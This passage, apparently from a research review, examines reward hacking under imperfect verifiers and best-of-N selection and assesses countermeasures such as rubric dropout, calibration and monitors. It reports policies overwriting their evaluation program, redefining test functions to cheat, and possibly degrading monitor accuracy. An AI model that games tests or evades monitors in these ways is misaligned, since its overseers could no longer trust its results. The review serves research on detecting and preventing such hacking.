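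Rarity also protected against exploits in other experiments. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the "python" error had no effect on an instruction-tuned model that never wrote the word. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in judges and found that policies took longer to discover biases less closely connected to the task. *Checking the Checkers* reports that discovery took 68 to 478 steps and that two of the eight biases were never exploited. After discovery, the size of the bonus hardly affected how quickly an exploit spread. In one setting, the exploit took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

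Selection-aware training also can't reward an exploit that the policy never samples. But when scores are graded rather than pass/fail, it could shorten the delay before the policy learns a rare exploit with the highest score, as it did in the toy model.

### Whether the exploit works reliably

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also tested planted errors that occurred only some of the time. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" every time, accuracy collapsed. When it did so 80% of the time, accuracy improved late and reached a lower level. The Qwen model seemed to be collapsing at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the error, and training was only slightly slower than with a reliable verifier.

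A likely explanation is that GRPO makes an exploit more probable only if it passes more often than the average answer to the same prompt. An exploit that passes half the time does better than a starting policy that is right 21% of the time, but worse than a policy that has learned to be right 60% of the time. Learning to answer correctly can therefore stop GRPO from reinforcing an unreliable exploit before it spreads. This can't happen with an exploit that always passes, because the average answer can't pass more often than it does.

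Arunkumar and colleagues' results show why average verifier accuracy doesn't capture this. They measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, an error that also matters for best-of-N. A verifier with 30% random errors per feature did so 31% of the time, compared with 21% for the sufficiency verifier, so the noisy verifier would be the worse selector on those explanations. Yet training against it ended at a true reward of 0.641, close to the sufficiency verifier's average of 0.653. Across their original runs, over-generous verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as over-strict ones for the same amount of misranking that reached the policy.

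Training for best-of-N selection could favor unreliable exploits over honest answers when the reward is a graded verifier score. Suppose honest answers always score 0.7, while an exploit scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training favors honest answers because their average score is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for exploits. If only the highest of four scores counts, that score averages 0.94 for four exploits and is still 0.7 for four honest answers.

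A pass-or-fail check wouldn't reverse the preference in this way, but pass@k training could slow the progress in solving problems legitimately that removes the exploit's advantage. On a prompt where the verifier accepts 21% of answers, the pass@32 gradient is about 2% as large as the ordinary gradient.

### Whether many prompts accept the same exploit

Li and colleagues varied how many of their 64 multiplication problems shared an accepted wrong answer, but kept the number of accepted wrong answers per problem constant. Measuring the verifier's error rate on a fixed set of answers would therefore not have revealed any difference. With GRPO, the average share of exploits among accepted answers fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on one problem, and rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer worked on all of them. The share rose rather than fell once the same wrong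 answer worked on about a quarter of the problems.

That threshold depended on the optimizer and on which problems the model wrote the wrong answer to. With plain gradient descent it was about 7%, but with Adam, large training steps made even exploits that worked on a single problem grow. In a variant where the starting model wrote the wrong answer about equally often on every problem, training suppressed an exploit that worked on half of them, because it kept being penalised on the other half.

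Li and colleagues showed how much the consistency of a verifier's errors can matter by comparing two repairs that eliminated the same number of errors. One repair removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed a different wrong answer from each problem. After training, accuracy was 8 points higher with the first repair than with the second, and 38 points higher when the training steps were larger.

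The model had only about 100,000 parameters and gave two-digit answers, so these numbers may not carry over to language models. The mechanism would still fit some of the findings, because a gap in one programming problem's tests usually helps only on that problem, while padding works on almost any explanation. Li and colleagues suggest this as a reason earlier studies disagree, but they haven't tested it on larger models.

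Selection-aware training could increase or reduce reward hacking here, because pass@k gives little weight to prompts the model already passes often, whether or not their verifiers accept the exploit.

### Whether honest success is scarce

Lyu and colleagues observed exploitation only on hard problems. Their hard set contained problems the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and their easy set contained problems it solved five to seven times. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns and in none of the 12 on easy problems. The two sets also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

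GRPO's reward calculation explains the pattern. In a group of eight answers, an accepted answer gets credit of

√(7(1 − a)/(8a))

where a is the fraction of the group that the judge accepts. Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% to easy ones, which gives credits of about 1.9 and 0.7. An exploit that the judge accepts 60% of the time is also better than the average answer to a hard problem, but slightly worse than the average answer to an easy one.

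*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) provides more direct evidence from programming tasks in which the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it, as *Checking the Checkers* explains. The policies first tried to overwrite it and failed, went back to solving problems, and later hacked successfully. The researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, without changing the tasks. Hacking returned sooner with lower limits in both models tested. Easier tasks prevented its return in Phi-4-mini but not in Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them.

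Of these conditions, selection-aware training probably affects the scarcity of honest success most. The pass@8 weight is about 1.7 for a prompt with a 20% acceptance rate and 0.006 for one with a 64% rate, so training would concentrate on the kind of problem where Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation. If the policy can find correct answers to these problems, they get the same extra weight as exploits, and honest success may become less scarce. If it can't, the extra weight goes to exploits.

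### What this baseline leaves undecided

These experiments show that reward hacking can become severe without selection-aware training. In Moya and colleagues' language-model run, about 98% of accepted answers were exploits by the end. A selection-aware run could hardly have produced a higher share, so comparing final results would show no amplification even if selection-aware training had reached that share in half the time. A useful comparison would have to follow both runs from the start, or use a verifier error that ordinary training exploits only partly.

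The experiments also train policies only on the faulty verifier's score. They don't compare this with training on the true reward of the answer the verifier selects. Evidence that policies exploit weak verifiers doesn't count against that method, because the policies in these experiments were rewarded for answers that the verifier mistakenly scored highly.

The published averages also don't determine how often best-of-N would return an exploit, because exploit rates differ between prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues count false credits for separate criteria, so an answer with several false credits might still be the best candidate. For the arithmetic models, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 shows how often a reliable verifier could select a correct answer, but not what a different faulty verifier would select.

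The studies also cover a narrow range of models. *Checking the Checkers* found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and that few of the trained policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Researchers planted many of the exploits, either in the verifier or in the policy's fine-tuning data.

Lyu and colleagues' set-up could provide the missing comparison with few changes. They already draw eight answers per prompt, measure how often each exploit appears before training, and grade answers with a checker that isn't used in training. Running pass@8 training from the same starting models, against the same judges, would show whether exploits become common sooner than under ordinary training. Applying best-of-N to both sets of trained models would then show whether users receive more exploits from the pass@8 models.

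## Tests of countermeasures

A countermeasure that works is evidence about what causes exploitation. If a system gets more answers right when it draws fewer candidates, the damage came from the highest-scoring candidates. If varying the grading criteria during training helps, the policy was probably learning to satisfy particular criteria. But researchers have tested several defences only on a fixed model, and a policy trained against a defended verifier may learn to get around the defence.

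### Rewarding rank instead of score

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that BOND's reward resists hacking, partly because rank ignores the size of a score. Using ranks does rule out one kind of failure. Kwa and colleagues showed that with heavy-tailed scores, a policy can reach an enormous average score while hardly moving from the starting model. Ranks can't exceed 1, so a high average rank requires a substantial change. For example, raising the average from 0.5 to 0.9 requires a KL divergence of at least 1.3 nats from the starting model.

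Calibrating the scores doesn't correct a wrong ranking, however. Balashankar and colleagues prove that if a reward model scores one answer at least as high as another, the first answer's calibrated score is also at least as high. Apart from ties, best-of-N therefore returns the same answer with calibrated scores as with raw ones, even if that answer is an exploit.

Balashankar and colleagues tested calibration by adding misleading phrases to the reward model's training data. They added "Sure" to the start of the preferred replies in the helpfulness data, and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to those in the harmlessness data. In the test set, they attached the phrases to the rejected replies instead, so a reward model that relied on them would choose wrongly. Calibrated reward models were more accurate on this test than uncalibrated ones.

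This result is hard to reconcile with their proof. If accuracy means the share of pairs in which the preferred reply scores higher, exact calibration can't reverse the order of any pair, because both replies answer the same prompt. Ties might explain the improvement. The calibration compares each reply with 100 samples, so two replies that beat the same number get the same score. If a tie counts as half right, ties pull accuracy towards 50%, which looks like an improvement when the planted phrase has pushed accuracy below 50%. The calibrated models might also have differed in some other way.

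The test also measured the accuracy of a reward model, not how often a trained policy exploited it. In separate experiments without planted phrases, Balashankar and colleagues trained policies on calibrated scores. On helpfulness and harmlessness, these policies had higher win rates at a given KL divergence than policies trained on raw scores. This could be because they hacked the reward less, or because calibration puts scores for different prompts on a common scale. A more direct test would be to train policies on the corrupted reward model, with and without calibration, and count how often their replies begin with "Sure".

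### Choosing how strongly to select

HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, leaves the reward model unchanged and finds the strength of selection at which true reward peaks. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, which a developer could get once from a judge too expensive for everyday use. It converts the proxy scores to ranks u, estimates the true reward r(u) at each rank, and finds the N for which

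∫ r(u) · (1 + N · ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

The left side is the rate at which expected true reward changes with N, so it is zero at a peak.

HedgeTune can also keep N fixed and tune a temperature. In soft best-of-N, the probability of choosing a candidate with score s is proportional to exp(λ · s). Setting λ to zero gives a random choice, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N.

In the toy model, where 20% of samples are correct and 1% are exploits, reducing N from 32 to its best value of 14 raises the share of correct answers returned from 72% to 83%. Keeping all 32 candidates and setting λ to 7 instead raises it to about 86%, because a typical batch contains six correct answers, which together outweigh a single exploit.

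Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar test on 60,000 responses to one prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When the two disagreed on only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with the best λ produced about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

They also trained small proxy reward models, with 44 million parameters, on labels from an established reward model that served as the true reward. A well-chosen λ reached the peak in cases where true reward rose and then fell. When the proxy conflicted with true reward throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which amounts to ignoring the verifier.

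These gains support the view that much of the damage comes from errors among the top scores. But tuning doesn't make exploits rarer, and Khalaf and colleagues kept the policy fixed. Suppose training in the toy model raises exploits from 1% to 10% of samples and leaves correct answers at 20%. The old choice of N = 14 then returns a correct answer only 22% of the time, while the new best choice, N = 5, does so 42% of the time. The developer would need new true scores after training to find this N, and might benefit more from using those scores as the training reward.

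### Penalising unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of unusual answers instead of weakening selection for every answer. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, using only typical answers from the policy. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, so they use its error α as a penalty and select the answer with the highest r − λ · α.

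They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the penalty network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
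| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. On the two harder benchmarks, the system did best when it ignored the reward model's score and chose the most familiar answer. This is good evidence that many of the reward model's worst errors were on unusual answers. The choice of features also mattered, since accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9% when the network predicted random features instead of the reward model's.

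Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the answer the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first.

Yu and colleagues didn't train the policy against the penalised score, and doing so could cause two problems. Answers better than the starting model's might look unfamiliar, so the penalty could hold back real progress. Retraining the penalty network on the new policy's answers would help, but any exploit that had become common would then count as typical. Their comparison of network designs gives a hint of this second problem. The networks that predicted the features most accurately were worse at selection, apparently because they also predicted unusual answers well.

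For evidence on training, the closest experiment is PET, a method that Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply before the policy learns anything. PET adjusts the reward model to minimise

score of its best-of-N winners − score of reference answers + β · error in predicting human preferences

The first term lowers the scores of answers the reward model currently rates highly, whether or not they deserve it. The last term limits this by requiring the reward model to still predict which answers people preferred. Best-of-N is a convenient way to find high-scoring answers because it already selects for them, so no second model has to be trained to exploit the reward model.

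On summaries of Reddit posts, PET raised the best-of-N win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues then trained a policy on the adjusted reward without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from the starting model but generally did as well as or better than policies from leading methods, including direct preference optimization. So a pessimistic reward can remain useful under at least some training against it. But PET finds overrated answers by sampling from a fixed policy, so it will usually miss exploits that this policy almost never produces. The theoretical guarantee likewise covers only selection policies whose answers are represented in the preference data.

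### Varying the criteria during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, build their defence into the policy's training. A language model grades each answer against a list of criteria, about 30 for a typical medical question. At every step, they drop a random share of the criteria and score all 16 answers to a prompt on those that remain. A template that satisfies "well-organized" then earns credit for it only when that criterion is kept.

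GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers on separate benchmarks. These are its scores for a policy with 8 billion parameters:

| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
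| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The difference persisted when Yang and colleagues trained for longer, so dropout did more than briefly delay the decline.

Results from two variants suggest that policies exploit criteria that reward the same behaviour step after step. Many criteria overlap, so dropping one may leave a near-copy that rewards the same behaviour. If each of four equivalent criteria is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all four are absent only 6% of the time, compared with 50% if they are dropped as a block. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in the six settings tested. A method that instead gave more weight to the criteria on which the answers differed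 most scored 27.0% on the medical benchmark, below the 28.2% without any defence.

The numbers are uncertain because most settings had only one run. Yang and colleagues repeated one setting, a policy with 4 billion parameters on medical questions. Two runs with 50% dropout scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so only the first run showed a gain. Block dropout's largest gain, 2.8 points, is measured against the weaker of these two runs.

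All of these policies were trained on single answers, and dropout could work badly with training for best-of-N selection. Suppose a rubric has two criteria and each training step keeps one at random. If some answers in a batch satisfy only the first criterion and others only the second, at least one answer always gets full marks. Training on the best score would therefore reward this batch as much as one whose answers satisfy both criteria, even though its best answer would get only half marks on the full rubric. Ordinary training avoids this problem because each partial answer earns only half marks on average.

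### Repairing a verifier or adding another

The most direct way to test whether a verifier error causes an exploit is to remove the error. Lyu and colleagues had planted 14 patterns in the policy, so it had other exploits readily available when they repeated four training runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In all four, the policy went on to exploit a different one. By contrast, Froger and colleagues found that adding one check on style was enough to stop the hacking they had seen.

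A more accurate verifier isn't always safer either. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges, with accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3% on the policy's own answers. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other, an error that hardly affected its accuracy because the untrained policy almost never wrote "{". In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger judge reduced exploitation but didn't end it.

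In *Steering RL Training*, a second verifier, or monitor, penalises exploits during training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved programming problems and could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. Without a defence, it cheated in 79% of answers by the end of training. Penalising every exploit reduced this to about zero. When the monitor was right 90% of the time, the model still learned to cheat in one of three runs. A monitor that used the model's internal activations was only 80% accurate but prevented cheating in all three runs.

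In the runs where the model did learn to cheat, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one of these runs, the model's answers became much longer, and the monitor, another language model, judged long answers less accurately. There were too few runs to establish that the models had learned to evade the monitors. Still, any monitor that affects the reward becomes another verifier that the model can learn to exploit.

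Developers can also combine several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious combined score:

−β · log(average of exp(−r/β))

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose four reward models all score an honest answer at 0.8, while three score an exploit at 1.2 and the fourth scores it at 0. The exploit has the higher average, 0.9, but with β = 0.5 its combined score is only 0.57, compared with 0.8 for the honest answer. The combined score approaches the plain average as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. The formula offers no protection against an exploit that all four models overrate equally.

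### Using the deployed verifier in training

Chow and colleagues got better results by training with the same verifier that would later select the answers. But avoiding exploits seems to require a separate verifier that the policy hasn't trained against. Both can be right, because a verifier can be used either to reward answers during training or to select them.

Selecting answers with a separate verifier helps when the training reward is flawed. Suppose a policy trained with verifier A produces samples that are 20% correct and 40% exploits, meaning wrong answers that A accepts. If A also selects the answers, 67% of those it accepts are exploits. If verifier B selects them instead, and accepts every correct answer but only a tenth of the exploits, the share of exploits among accepted answers falls to 17%. If B learned from the same data as A and accepts 60% of the exploits, the share is 55%.

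During training, Chow and colleagues' best method rewarded the policy based on whether the deployed verifier selected a correct response, so the policy lost reward when the verifier made a mistake. A policy trained without this verifier gets no such signal about the verifier's errors.

A developer without a reliable reward could use A for selection and B for the reward. An exploit of A would then be rewarded only if B also accepted it, so training would discourage errors that only A makes and encourage errors that both make. None of the experiments discussed here tests this. A developer could also correct the reward with occasional reliable labels. Moya and colleagues use correctness labels in training only through audits, which correct the faulty verifier's signal.

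Whichever arrangement a developer chooses, measuring its effect requires a verifier that was not used in training. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, identifies three ways to assess a verifier: how well it agrees with human labels, how well a policy trained on it performs, and how it behaves under a search for its mistakes. Lyu and colleagues' more accurate judge would do well on the first and badly on the other two. Wan and colleagues also find that verifiers tend to be less trustworthy the cheaper and more readily available their verdicts are. This favours training with a cheap verifier and saving an expensive one for evaluation, as Yang and colleagues did with a judge that cost 20 times as much as their training judge.

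Even a held-out verifier becomes a less reliable measure if a developer uses it to make choices. Suppose 30 checkpoints of a policy are equally good, and the held-out verifier scores each with a random error that has a standard deviation of one point. The checkpoint with the highest score will look about two points better than it is. The developer has in effect run best-of-30 with the held-out verifier, and needs a fresh check to measure how good the chosen checkpoint is.
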